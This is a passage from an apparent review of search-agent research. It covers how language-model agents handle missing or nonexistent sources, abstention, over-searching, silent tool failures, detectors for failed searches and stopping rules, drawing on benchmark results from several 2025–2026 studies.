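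Adding to the warning that the agents could answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers to 18.2%. When the harness withheld the failed count, 1.7% of answers were wrong. The agents did not produce that last result alone, because the harness also rejected any count that had not passed the check and, after two rejections, answered "cannot be determined" itself. A general prompt to be cautious, with no evidence that anything was wrong, left 73.3% of answers wrong. This fits the small effect of the system-prompt instruction on the Qwen models and Haiku, since an agent that is allowed to abstain may still not recognise when it should.

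Dip and colleagues also ran three OpenAI models. A warning alone cut wrong answers from 89% to 11% in GPT-5.6 Sol, so the strongest models don't always ignore their tools. The catalogue's records were synthetic, so Sol could not have remembered the counts, whereas Opus 5.5 had Wikipedia facts to fall back on. That may partly explain why Sol complied and Opus 5.5 didn't, but GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna had nothing to remember either and still gave wrong counts in 54% and 63% of runs after a warning.

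Error messages also affect what agents do next. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, made tool calls fail and varied the error text. When a call exceeded a service's rate limit, agents completed 6% of the tasks if the message was "Wait before retrying." and 88% if it named the call to repeat. When a login had expired, GPT-6 Astra completed 6% of tasks if the message required a terminal command that the agent couldn't run, and 75% if it gave only the cause. Every failure in these tests could be repaired. When a source is missing from the index, repeating the search won't help, so the error message should instead name a step such as trying another source or reporting that the search found nothing.

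### How a tool could detect a miss

A real search tool has to detect a miss from its match scores or by having another model examine the passages, because it doesn't have the experimenters' list of missing sources.

The simplest way to detect a failed search is to check whether its best score falls below a fixed threshold, which common software toolkits make easy. Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *The Magnitude Mirage*, tested this on 11 retrieval methods and 28 data sets. They measured AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen successful search gets a higher confidence value than a randomly chosen failed one. It is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect detector. On queries that need logical reasoning, using the best score as the confidence value gave an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.61, because retrieval methods give high scores to documents that are on the right topic but break some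 condition in the query.

The gap between the best score and the lowest one returned works better. A passage that answers the query tends to score well above the others, while a failed search tends to return passages with similar scores. For one retrieval model on ordinary topic searches, using the gap raised the AUROC from 0.58 to 0.72. On the reasoning queries, the gap and related measures of spread reached only about 0.59 to 0.65 for dense retrieval. These measures could also fail on the cork question, because Part 2 would score well above shop pages for cork tiles.

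Veselý, Průšek and Franc (2026), in *Your Retriever Already Knows*, trained a detector on 24 measurements, mostly of how the retrieval scores are distributed. On eight document collections, it reached an AUROC of 0.856 and took 2 milliseconds per query. A language model that read the retrieved pages and judged whether they were sufficient reached 0.649 and took 6.3 seconds per query. Combining the two raised the AUROC only slightly, to 0.863. On a set of Czech nuclear regulations, where a third of the questions concerned topics missing from the collection, the combination reached 0.911. The score-based detector's AUROC fell to 0.706 on a subject area left out of its training, so anyone who installs one would need examples from their own collection.

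Chandradevan and colleagues added several detectors to the search tool, which returned the explained refusal whenever a detector flagged a search as failed. One detector used 14 statistics of the BM25 scores. Another was a reranker, a model that rescores each match by processing the query and passage together. The last was a language model that removed passages unable to support an answer, and the tool refused if none remained. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, again with Natural Questions first. "Recall" is the share of questions with holes on which the tool refused at least once, and "false refusals" is the share of answerable questions on which it did so.

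| Detector | Recall (%) | False refusals (%) | Abstained on holes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 15 / 12 |
| Score patterns | 16 / 37 | 5 / 7 | 26 / 26 |
| Reranker, strict setting | 26 / 39 | 4 / 6 | 29 / 32 |
| Reranker, looser setting | 46 / 61 | 8 / 11 | 45 / 45 |
| Language model as judge | 61 / 71 | 28 / 34 | 54 / 57 |
| Experimenters' knowledge | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 91 / 97 |

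No detector that looks at one query at a time can catch every deletion from the index. If an agent's query is too poor to find the supporting passages even in the intact index, deleting them doesn't change the results. Refusing only when the deletion had changed the results gave recalls of 86% and 89%.

The reliability of a refusal also depends on how common holes are. Based on the figures for Natural Questions, if half of all questions have holes, 86% of the strict reranker's refusals are correct, compared with 68% of the judge's. If only one question in ten has a hole, those shares fall to 40% and 19%, so most refusals are wrong. The judge catches the most holes, but in a well-stocked collection it would mainly turn agents away from questions the collection can answer.

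False refusals lower the accuracy of agents that obey them. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on answerable HotpotQA questions fell from 32% to 28% with the score-pattern detector and to 24% with the judge. The model rarely searched a second time, so it seldom recovered from a false refusal.

Chandradevan and colleagues conclude that the detector is the weak point for compliant agents. Their figures support this for the Qwen models but less clearly for Haiku. The score-pattern detector refused at least once on 67% of Haiku's HotpotQA questions with holes, yet Haiku's abstention rose only from 41% to 42%. Haiku makes several searches per question, so a refusal usually appears alongside other results that look normal. The judge raised Haiku's abstention to 57%, but it issued false refusals on 52% of answerable questions and lowered Haiku's accuracy on them from 54% to 45%. A detector has to be right on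 nearly every search to have much effect on an agent that searches often.

### Empty results that are not true

An empty result is evidence about the collection only if the tool ran the query the agent intended. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commercial service for finding people by job. A request for people with the seniority "vp" at companies of 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 results. Changing "vp" to "vice_president" returned none, because the vendor doesn't use that term. Writing the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma returned 160,884 results, exactly as many as leaving the range out, so the service had ignored the range. The service returned a success code in every case.

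Li and colleagues sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. Where a service's machine-readable description stated the rule for a field, software could check the request, and all 111 malformed requests produced an error. Where the rule appeared only in prose, 44 of 61 requests failed silently. (The study reached the vendors through a service run by Monid, an organisation with which its authors are affiliated, as they disclose.)

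Researchers gave twelve language models ordinary tasks. One field accepted at least 18 terms, but its description mentioned only one as an example, and the models chose an unaccepted term in all 88 attempts. Listing the accepted terms in the machine-readable description eliminated this error. Of 94 runs that ended with no results, only 11 included a retry with a different value, and no retry succeeded. One agent tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity" when the vendor's term was "it". In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such records existed, although they did.

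Letting tools return an empty list doesn't always prevent errors. In the Wikipedia experiment, agents that received an empty list abstained, which was right because the answer was missing, but in Li and colleagues' study, agents that received an empty result wrongly reported that the information was absent. An empty result can mean that nothing matches or that the tool couldn't interpret the request, and the agent often can't tell which from one response.

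A second query sometimes can. Li and colleagues suggest repeating a search without its filter to see whether records appear. Dip and colleagues use a stricter check for counts. Let *N*(*A*) be the number of records that meet condition *A*. A service that applies its filters properly must satisfy

*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*)

If the service ignores everything about *B*, both terms on the left equal *N*(*A*) and the sum is twice what it should be. Of 15 public research services tested, 11 had at least one silent fault, and one count was 691 times too large. The check can't catch every fault, since some errors keep the two sides equal. It also assumes that every record either meets a condition or doesn't, so missing values can break it. And it needs exact counts, which a list of the five best-matching passages doesn't provide.

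Search tools can also return incomplete results without warning. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, examined 15 scientific databases that agents reach through ToolUniverse, a collection of tools, and confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. They traced 52 to the databases' programming interfaces and 25 to the wrappers, the code that connects those interfaces to the agent. The test cases came from a deliberate search for weaknesses, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often such failures occur in normal use.

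Missing data was the most common problem. A database might return the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent would then describe them as "the records". Singh and colleagues found that agents usually told the user about an obvious error such as a failed login but often didn't mention that results might be cut off. This matters because the most reliable way to check that a source doesn't exist is to look in a complete catalogue. If the Northern Standards Board's catalogue returned only its first 1,000 entries, NSB 4417-3 could be missing from the list even if the board had issued it.

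## How long agents search when the answer is not there

In the Wikipedia experiment with deleted articles, every agent averaged fewer than the eight searches allowed, and the two Qwen models often guessed after one search. In other studies, agents use up their whole search budget on unanswerable questions. In the same test, one model can stop early while another uses its whole budget, so a rate of over-searching means little without knowing the model, the kind of question and the budget.

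### The price of a correct response

Xie and colleagues built the test set that includes the World Cup, tiger and Georgia questions. They matched unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and meaning, which made it harder for a model to recognise the unanswerable ones by their style. They ran nine models on the set, once without a search tool and once with up to ten searches per question.

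They count a response as correct if the model answers an answerable question correctly or abstains on an unanswerable one. Their measure of over-searching, Tokens Per Correctness, is the total cost of all questions divided by the number of correct responses:

Tokens Per Correctness = Σ cost(*q*) / Σ correct(*q*)

cost(*q*) = *g* + 0.25*x* + 500*s*

For each question *q*, the model generates *g* tokens, reads *x* tokens and runs *s* searches.

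Suppose an agent answers one question correctly at a cost of 1,000. On the cork question, it then runs eight searches, generates 600 tokens and reads 12,000. This adds 600 for generation, 3,000 for reading and 4,000 for searches, or 7,600 in all. If it answers with the limit from Part 2, which is wrong, it has one correct response for a total of 8,600. If it abstains, which counts as correct, it has two, at 4,300 each. If it had abstained after three searches, with 300 tokens generated and 3,200 read, each correct response would have cost 1,800.

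A low score isn't always good, because an agent that replied "I don't know" to every question would be right on half of this test set while using only a few tokens per question. The score is only informative alongside the two accuracy rates.

### Search helped answers more than it harmed abstention

The table shows averages for the nine models. Each cell gives the figure without search, then the figure with search.

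| Kind of unanswerable question | Correct answers on matched answerable questions (%) | Abstained on unanswerable questions (%) | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7 / 60.2 | 65.0 / 60.4 | 400 / 813 |
| False premise | 50.8 / 65.3 | 69.6 / 60.7 | 301 / 730 |
| Underspecified | 73.8 / 80.6 | 27.7 / 22.0 | 441 / 757 |
| Overall | 55.5 / 68.8 | 54.7 / 47.7 | 382 / 765 |

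Xie and colleagues report an overall gain of 24.0% in answer accuracy and a loss of 12.8% in abstention. These are relative changes, equivalent to a gain of 13.3 percentage points and a loss of 7.0 percentage points.

Search made most models abstain less often, but usually by only a few points, so even the seven-point drop overstates its effect on a typical model. One small model, Hermes3-3B, abstained on 60.8% of unanswerable questions without search and on only 27.5% with it. The other eight averaged 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it, and one of them, Kimi-K2, abstained slightly more often when it could search. The nine models' individual rates without search average 53.6%, which doesn't match the overall figure of 54.7%.

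Search also cannot be the main reason that models answer underspecified questions, because they abstained on only about a quarter of these before they had a search tool.

Xie and colleagues also estimated how many searches were unnecessary. For each question that a model handled correctly, they cut the run short at earlier and earlier points and checked whether the model would still have responded correctly. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. That is about 70% more than needed, but only about one extra search for every four questions. The estimate excludes questions that models got wrong, including unanswerable questions that they answered, which for most models used the most resources of any outcome.

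### Raising the limit from 0 to 19 searches

One experiment varied the maximum number of searches that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, could make. Each accuracy figure below is the mean of the share of answerable questions the model answered correctly and the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained.

| Maximum searches | Mean accuracy (%) | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|
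| 0 | 57.40 | 722 |
| 1 | 59.85 | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.85 | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.70 | 6,510 |
| 11 | 60.80 | 7,666 |
| 19 | 60.05 | 9,120 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the first three searches. Accuracy on answerable questions peaked at around seven searches, while abstention fell from 52.3% with no searches to 46.3% with a limit of 19. Overall accuracy fell by about ten questions out of 1,188 between limits of 3 and 19, so the extra searches appear to have done nothing for accuracy and roughly doubled the cost.

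The shape of this curve is more reliable than its values. In the main comparison, o4-mini used only 1,020 tokens per correct response with up to ten searches, far fewer than at any point on the curve that includes search.

More reasoning had a similar effect to more searching. Raising o4-mini's reasoning setting from low to high increased the tokens used per correct response from 517 to 1,492, raised answer accuracy by half a point and lowered abstention by 1.2 points. The deep-research version of o4-mini, which OpenAI built for long investigations, used 38,900 tokens per correct response. Xie and colleagues compare this with GPT-4o-mini without search, which used 221 times fewer. o4-mini with ordinary search used about 38 times fewer. Of these three, the deep-research version had the highest answer accuracy and the lowest abstention rate.

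### Few pages contradict the question

Abstention varied much more with what the search returned. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the retrieved documents into "positive" ones, which seemed to support an answer, and "negative" ones, which indicated that the question had no answer. The six models in this analysis abstained on 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when the search returned only positive documents, and on 89% to 99% when it returned only negative ones.

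This is a correlation, because the researchers grouped the questions by what the models happened to retrieve. A question that brings up only negative documents may also have an obvious flaw, as the one about tigers' eggs does. To test the effect directly, the researchers added ten artificial negative documents per question to the collection. On average, abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. They suggest that the added documents may have ranked too low to be retrieved, or that positive documents outnumbered them, so the experiment doesn't show how much a negative document helps once the agent reads it.

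Negative documents made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for unanswerable questions. The share would probably be lower for the cork question, since no page says that the board never issued Part 3.

When researchers replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web text that excluded it, the cost of a correct response rose 3.6 times, but the models still abstained about 50% of the time. If they had treated weak results as evidence that the answer was missing, they should have abstained more often.

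Changing the prompt worked better than adding documents. The researchers tried telling the models that they could abstain, showing them examples of abstention, and having them judge whether a question was answerable before responding. These changes raised abstention by an average of 11.5 points, lowered answer accuracy by one to two points, and reduced the average cost. Showing examples worked best, but the models still failed to abstain on more than a third of unanswerable questions.

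All the models in this study date from 2024 and 2025.

### Newer agents that search to the limit

Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HopRefusalBench*, tested ten more recent models on 889 unanswerable questions. The questions are of the same three kinds as in the over-searching study, which was by a different team. Each question takes two to five steps, one of which cannot be completed. For example, to answer one question, an agent must find the official language of the country that will host the 2050 edition of a sports competition that is described but not named. The agent can work out that the competition is the Olympics, but nobody knows which country will host it.

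The agents could make up to eight searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, each returning three documents. The prompt contained only the question and didn't mention abstention. If an agent used all eight searches without giving a final response, the run ended with no extra turn to answer.

In the table, "refused correctly" means the agent identified the actual flaw, for example by asking for the missing detail or saying that the host isn't known yet. In the few remaining runs, the agent refused but gave a wrong or vague reason.

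| Model | Refused correctly, no search (%) | Refused correctly, with search (%) | Answered anyway, with search (%) | Used all searches, no response (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5 | 25.2 | 72.7 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6 | 26.8 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4 | 42.9 | 50.6 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 32.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4 | 16.2 | 26.1 | 54.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 36.8 | 24.0 | 39.9 | 33.9 |
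| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.5 | 18.7 | 39.4 | 40.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6 | 17.0 | 35.1 | 47.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.1 | 15.6 | 32.5 | 51.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.5 | 13.8 | 35.5 | 50.4 |

On average, 31% of runs used up the budget without returning a response, but the rate varied widely by model. GPT-5.4 did this on one of 889 questions and answered most of them as if nothing were wrong. Three models did it more than half the time. On the question about the 2050 host, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each made eight searches and returned no response.

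Correct refusals became less common with search in nine of the ten models, but several of these models were no more likely to answer the questions. GLM-5.1 answered 74.6% of them without search and 35.5% with it. Its correct refusals fell because half its runs with search ended before it gave any response. With a final turn, some of those runs might have ended in a refusal and others in a guess.

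An agent that runs out of searches also may not have over-searched. Qwen3.6-27B ran out on 40% of two-step questions and 73% of five-step ones. Eight searches may be too few for five steps, so on the longest questions an agent could run out before it reaches the flaw.

A more direct measure is how often agents kept searching after they had enough evidence to refuse. A language model acting as judge looked for that point in every run that ended with a response, and found one in 41% to 60% of them, depending on the model. Among runs with such a point, the share that included at least one more search after it ranged from 12% for GPT-5.4 to 58% for Kimi-K2.5. A human reviewer checked 43 runs and agreed with the judge on whether such a point existed in 95% of them.

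One example run shows how further searching can undo a correct refusal. A question depended on the team that Bo Jackson "currently plays for", though he retired from professional sport in the 1990s. Without search, Kimi-K2.5 pointed this out. With search, it found that Jackson was an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox, treated that as membership of the team, and answered after seven searches.

When these agents did refuse, they usually gave the right reason. Depending on the model, 85% to 98% of refusals identified the actual flaw. The difficulty was in deciding to refuse at all. (The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have helped, although more reasoning slightly reduced abstention in o4-mini.)

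### Long searches for answers that exist

Agents also search for a long time when the answer exists but they can't find it. To the agent, this can look much like searching for a document that doesn't exist.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 difficult questions about Korean topics for *K-BROWSECOMP* and gave ten models up to ten searches for each. Every question has an answer on the public web. Eight of the models averaged at least one more search on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. GPT-5.5 averaged 9.2 searches when it was wrong and 7.1 when it was right. The difference might be larger without the ten-search limit, because many failed runs came close to it.

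Harder questions could cause both the extra searches and the wrong answers, so Lee and colleagues also changed the search budget directly, doubling it to 20 searches for two models on a sample of 100 questions. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy fell from 29% to 28%, and K-EXAONE's rose from 12% to 16%. Changes of one and four questions could easily be due to chance. The experiment rules out a large benefit for these two models but is weak evidence about stronger ones.

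The study also gave 60 questions to native Korean speakers, with half an hour for each. They solved 9, answered 7 wrongly and used the full half hour on the other 44 without giving an answer. GPT-5.5 solved 26 of the same questions, answered 24 wrongly and gave no answer to 10. People who were stuck also kept searching until the limit, but they were much less likely to guess than GPT-5.5.

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, studied how six agents searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents to answer 830 difficult questions. Human annotators had marked which documents were relevant to each question and which were sufficient to answer it, so the researchers could tell what each search contributed. They divided each run into episodes, each made up of one search and any pages the agent opened before the next search.

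Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of episodes added no new relevant document. Incorrect runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones. But agents found their last useful document only 0.6 to 6.7 episodes later in the incorrect runs, so most of the extra searching turned up nothing useful. In 48% to 64% of incorrect runs, the agent never retrieved a document sufficient to answer the question.

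The agents that searched most weren't the most accurate. GLM 5.1 got 74.1% of questions right with a median of 14 searches, while gpt-oss-120b got 38.0% right with 33. Liu and Zhu compared agents on the same questions to rule out differences in difficulty. When only some agents had retrieved a sufficient document, those agents were right 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%. When agents disagreed on the answer, those that were right had made 14 fewer searches on average than those that were wrong.

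Liu and Zhu describe the many unsuccessful searches at the end of a failed run as "rational continuation under failed retrieval", since the agent still lacks the answer. Under the stopping rule described earlier, another search is worth making if its expected gain is greater than its cost. Searches are free in this benchmark, so it makes sense to continue until the agent reaches a limit. A user who pays for each search might stop earlier. The agents eventually found a sufficient document for between 60% and 86% of questions, depending on the agent, and by the 25th episode they were within 4 to 10 percentage points of their final levels.

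Stopping every run after 20 episodes would preserve an estimated 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers. The estimate assumes that the agent would give the same answer if the harness cut it off, so the true figure may be lower.

Whether an agent finds a good search direction may matter more than how many searches it runs. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-browsing questions, to problems that arose before the agent had found a reliable direction. Such an agent needs a different idea about where to look. If the source does not exist, as with NSB 4417-3, no new direction will help, but the agent has no simple way to tell whether the source is missing or it is looking in the wrong place.

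### Asking the user instead

The user may know something that the agent can't find by searching. In the cork example, the agent could ask where the number NSB 4417-3 came from, and the user's answer would point it to the brochure.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a benchmark built around this choice. Its 211 questions, mainly in Chinese, contain 463 deliberate ambiguities. Some could refer to several people or versions of a document, and 125 contain a factual error, the kind closest to the mistaken standard number. At each step the agent can search, answer, or ask a simulated user, who replies with a clue.

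When the prompt did not mention ambiguity, the best model answered 43.1% of questions correctly. Qwen3.6-Max asked a question in roughly one run in fourteen and answered 12.3% correctly. When the prompt mentioned ambiguity, average accuracy across ten models rose from 28.6% to 33.7%, and their average F1 score for detecting ambiguity rose from 45.3% to 64.9%. The F1 score combines how many ambiguities the models caught with how often they were right to suspect one.

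Tao and colleagues report that agents that kept searching instead of asking the user did worse than agents that guessed. This suggests that repeated searching is a poor substitute for information that only the user has. It doesn't mean that guessing is the better policy, because agents may search longest on the hardest questions. As in *HopRefusalBench*, the agents were fairly good at a step they often skipped, which here was asking the user. Without the extra prompt, between 79% and 95% of their clarifying questions were accurate, depending on the model.

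### Agents that stop too soon

Some agents search too little. In K-BrowseComp, the Korean model A.X-4.0 could make ten searches per question but averaged 1.4 on the questions it got wrong and 2.4 on those it got right. Its overall accuracy was 5.3%. Lee and colleagues found that it often accepted a plausible snippet before checking the rest of the question, a problem that a rule making it stop earlier would not fix.

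SeekBench, the benchmark in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), gives an agent's evidence at each turn one point if it is clear and one if it is sufficient to answer the question. The paper calls an agent overconfident if it answers with a score of zero, which is one way to define stopping too soon, and overcautious if it keeps searching with a score of two. In the 190 runs that experts annotated, some agents answered on insufficient evidence and others waited until they had enough.

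Their ideal agent answers if and only if the evidence scores two. That works when the answer can be found, but in a search for NSB 4417-3 the evidence will never be sufficient, so the agent would never answer. The rule also needs to let the agent stop by abstaining.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) lists both stopping too early and searching too long as search errors. An agent can stop before it has gathered everything the answer requires, or it can waste three or more steps on irrelevant pages or get stuck in a loop. Under the paper's instructions, the evaluator chooses one label for each run, but a run can contain both errors. Lee and colleagues describe agents that settle on a candidate too early and then use their remaining searches to confirm it. One agent, asked about a song from a television drama, settled on the wrong drama and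 returned a song from it. An agent that took 0.10 milligrams from Part 2 after one search and spent seven more looking for support would have settled too early and searched too long.

The kind of task probably explains part of the difference between studies. The models in the over-searching study averaged less than one search per question on the short factual questions they handled correctly, while the agents that Liu and Zhu followed typically made 14 to 33 searches per question. But task difficulty can't explain why GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 behaved so differently on the same 889 questions with the same search tool.

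### Documents that never existed

Neither the over-searching study nor *HopRefusalBench* has a separate category for documents that never existed, such as an unissued standard or an invented paper. The nearest example in *HopRefusalBench* is a question about the first number-one pop hit by an English scientist, whom the clues identify as Isaac Newton. GPT-5.4 had enough evidence to reject the question after its first search, but it generated another 15,248 tokens, switched from Isaac Newton to Olivia Newton-John, and gave the release date of her song "Magic".

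That question is easier to reject than the one about cork, because any biography of Newton shows that he lived centuries before pop music. All ten models did best on questions with false premises, correctly refusing 17% to 59% of them. Xie, Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because a search can turn up a page that directly contradicts the premise. There was often no such page for questions nobody could answer, and the models correctly refused only 11% to 27% of those. A question about an unissued standard has a false premise, but the agent can find as little evidence against it as for an unanswerable question, so the lower range may be a better guide to how often agents would correctly refuse it.

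The benchmark's test for "enough evidence" also excludes repeated failed searches. It counts a retrieved document if the document contradicts the premise, reveals what the question leaves out or establishes that nobody knows the answer. Excluding failed searches is reasonable for a question about Newton's pop career, but eight failed searches of a nearly complete index can be strong evidence that a standard was never issued, and they may be all the evidence the agent can get.

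## Why agents do not stop when they judge results useless

An agent that keeps searching after several failures may not have noticed that the results are useless. It may expect the next search to work, or not know that its searches are limited. It may also recognise that the results are useless and search again anyway. The remedy depends on the cause, since training an agent to judge passages better won't help if it already judges them correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested these explanations by separately recording what agents judged, expected and did.

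### An experiment with a broken search tool

The agents answered two-step questions from HotpotQA. Each question had its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. The agent had eight actions, including the one that submits an answer. To make a search fail, the researchers replaced its result with a paragraph from another question's collection. They used six patterns:

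- The tool always works.
- Every result fails.
- The first result fails, and the tool then recovers.
- The first two results fail before it recovers.
- The first three results fail before it recovers.
- The first two results are normal, and everything from the third onwards fails.

No simple stopping rule does well in all six patterns. If an agent gives up after one useless result, it misses the answers from a tool that would have recovered, but if it never gives up, it wastes its whole budget when the tool doesn't recover. The study's main success rate is the average over the six patterns.

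After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether that result was useful or useless. They then discarded the copy, so the question couldn't influence the run. For three models, they used further copies to ask for the probability that the agent would end up with the correct answer if it kept searching, and the probability that it would be correct if it answered immediately.

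The seven agents tested were four open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B), Search-R1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The main test had 300 questions, but Sonnet 5 received only 100 of them.

### Agents recognised the useless results

When every search failed, each model whose judgments the researchers recorded called 97% to 100% of the results useless. Most of these models could also recognize useful results. Haiku and three of the open models called a paragraph with the necessary facts useful 77% to 98% of the time when they first saw it, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time. Search-R1 was an exception and called 89% of genuine results useless.

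Yet five of the seven agents almost never stopped to answer after judging five results in a row useless. Llama-3.1-8B did so on 1 of 282 questions, Qwen3-8B on 1 of 292, Qwen2.5-7B on 3 of 122, Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284 and Haiku on 1 of 284. On almost all the others, they searched until they ran out of actions. Haiku could often have stopped and answered correctly, since it was right on 114 of the 284 questions when the researchers forced it to answer after the fifth useless result.

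Asking for a judgment might produce one that the agent would not otherwise have made. To check this, the researchers also examined the thoughts that the open models write before each action. Where a thought contained a judgment, it agreed with the answer from the copied conversation 87% to 96% of the time. After writing five times in a row that a result was useless, Llama-3.1-8B answered on 1 of 266 questions and Qwen3-8B on 1 of 287. These agents wrote that the result was no help and then searched again. (Qwen2.5-7B rarely writes a judgment, so this check shows little about it.)

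The agent in the cork example gets Part 2, which is on the right topic and so harder to dismiss than a paragraph about an unrelated subject. Zhang and colleagues tested two of these harder kinds of failure: irrelevant paragraphs from the question's own collection, and the right pages with the key sentences removed. The four open models still judged 76% to 97% of these results useless. After five such judgments in a row, they answered 2% to 23% of questions, more than before but still a minority.

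### Hoping for a better result

An agent can judge a result useless and still have good reason to search again, because the next query may work. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances of success if it continued, so optimism may explain part of its behaviour. Optimism explains the other two models less well, because they rarely answered immediately even when their own estimates favoured doing so. Llama-3.1-8B answered at 32 of 595 such points, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443.

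This is weaker evidence than the judgments. The models were told in the question that they had "an unspecified number" of interactions left, and the probabilities a small model reports when asked may have little to do with how it chooses its next action.

### How to tell what an agent is responding to

Suppose an agent answers with its sixth action, after five useless results. It may have been counting useless results, or it may answer with its sixth action whatever it finds. If every search fails from the start, the two explanations predict the same behaviour. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare runs at the same step:

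contrast = P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, but an earlier one judged useful)

Suppose an agent has seen five results in each of 200 runs. In 100 runs, it judged all five useless. In the other 100, it judged the second useful and the last three useless. If its next action is to answer in 40 runs of the first group and 10 of the second, the contrast is 0.40 − 0.10 = +0.30, so a longer series of useless results made it more likely to stop. The contrast is zero if the agent always answers with its sixth action, because it would answer in all 200 runs. It is also zero if the agent always waits for its last action, because it would answer in none of them. The contrast is negative if the agent answers mainly when it has already found something useful.

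The study averages this difference over decisions made after three to six results. It leaves out the final action, when every agent has a reason to answer.

An agent with some useful evidence may be right to answer, so a negative contrast isn't necessarily a fault. A further analysis separated the effect of useless results from that of earlier useful ones. In the three smaller models (seven or eight billion parameters), each extra useless result lowered the probability of answering by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

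The contrast also misses any agent that would stop after seven useless results. Such an agent scores zero because, with eight actions, its seventh result leaves only the final action. Runs with sixteen actions make this unlikely for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which answered 16 and 13 of 300 questions, respectively, when every search failed. Qwen2.5-7B answered 158, typically with its second action, so it often gave up after one useless result but hardly ever after more.

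### What changed when the prompt said more

The researchers then gave the agents information that might have been missing. Each cell in the table shows the average success rate in per cent, followed by the contrast.

| What the agent was given | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 19.2 / −0.11 | 26.3 / −0.02 | 44.8 / −0.06 | 50.9 / −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 21.3 / −0.16 | 26.9 / −0.19 | 42.3 / −0.32 | 51.7 / +0.01 |
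| Permission, action limit and counter | 32.8 / −0.18 | 31.2 / −0.10 | 46.4 / −0.20 | 58.1 / 0.00 |
| Permission, and a rule to answer after five useless results | 20.6 / −0.31 | 26.7 / +0.09 | 43.9 / −0.18 | 52.6 / +0.08 |
| Permission, limit, counter and a price per call | 32.6 / −0.18 | 31.7 / −0.17 | 45.8 / −0.19 | 57.5 / +0.09 |
| Running count of useless results | 36.0 / −0.24 | 26.6 / −0.14 | 42.6 / −0.15 | not run |
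| Five-result rule enforced by the harness | 23.7 / +0.33 | 32.8 / +0.37 | 47.4 / +0.33 | 57.2 / +0.33 |
| Enforced rule, permission, limit and counter | 37.5 / +0.21 | 33.7 / +0.27 | 47.8 / +0.20 | 57.8 / +0.19 |

Being allowed to answer from memory had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B answered earlier, whether or not the search tool was about to start working. When the tool recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any genuine result.

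Telling the agents that they had eight actions and that an unanswered question counted as wrong made the smaller models answer much more often. But when every search failed, 51% to 79% of their answers came on the last action. Doubling the limit to sixteen moved the median answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls per question rose from 7.0 to 14.4, while its success rate with a failing tool fell from 5.7% to 5.0%. Not knowing the limit helps explain why these agents ended without an answer, but when told about it, they still tended to keep going until they reached it.

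Qwen3-32B, by contrast, typically answered on its sixth action under the shorter limit and its seventh under the longer one. Still, at a given step, it was no more likely to answer if every result so far had been useless than if at least one had been useful.

Writing the stopping rule into the prompt partly worked for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B but did not work for the other two models. When each call deducted 0.05 points and a correct answer earned one point, the smaller models still answered at the deadline. To rule out that the agents were losing count, the researchers wrote each judgment and the running total into the conversation and asked the agent to consider whether to continue. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose to 36.0%, but it achieved this by answering early regardless of the results.

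On 200 questions, Haiku's success rate was 66.3% with the price, compared with 61.1% with the enforced rule, 56.1% with the rule in words and 51.8% with the basic prompt. The comparison somewhat favours the two new prompts, because the researchers corrected some formatting problems before running them. With the price, Haiku answered almost every question, at about the same point whatever it had found. A developer who only wants more correct answers might do better with a sentence stating a price than with a stopping rule.

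### Letting the harness decide

Under the enforced rule, after the agent judges five results in a row useless, the harness removes the search and lookup actions and tells the agent to give its final answer. The positive contrasts in the table follow from this design, so they provide no new evidence about the agents. The rule's effect on success and the results of changing the limit are more informative.

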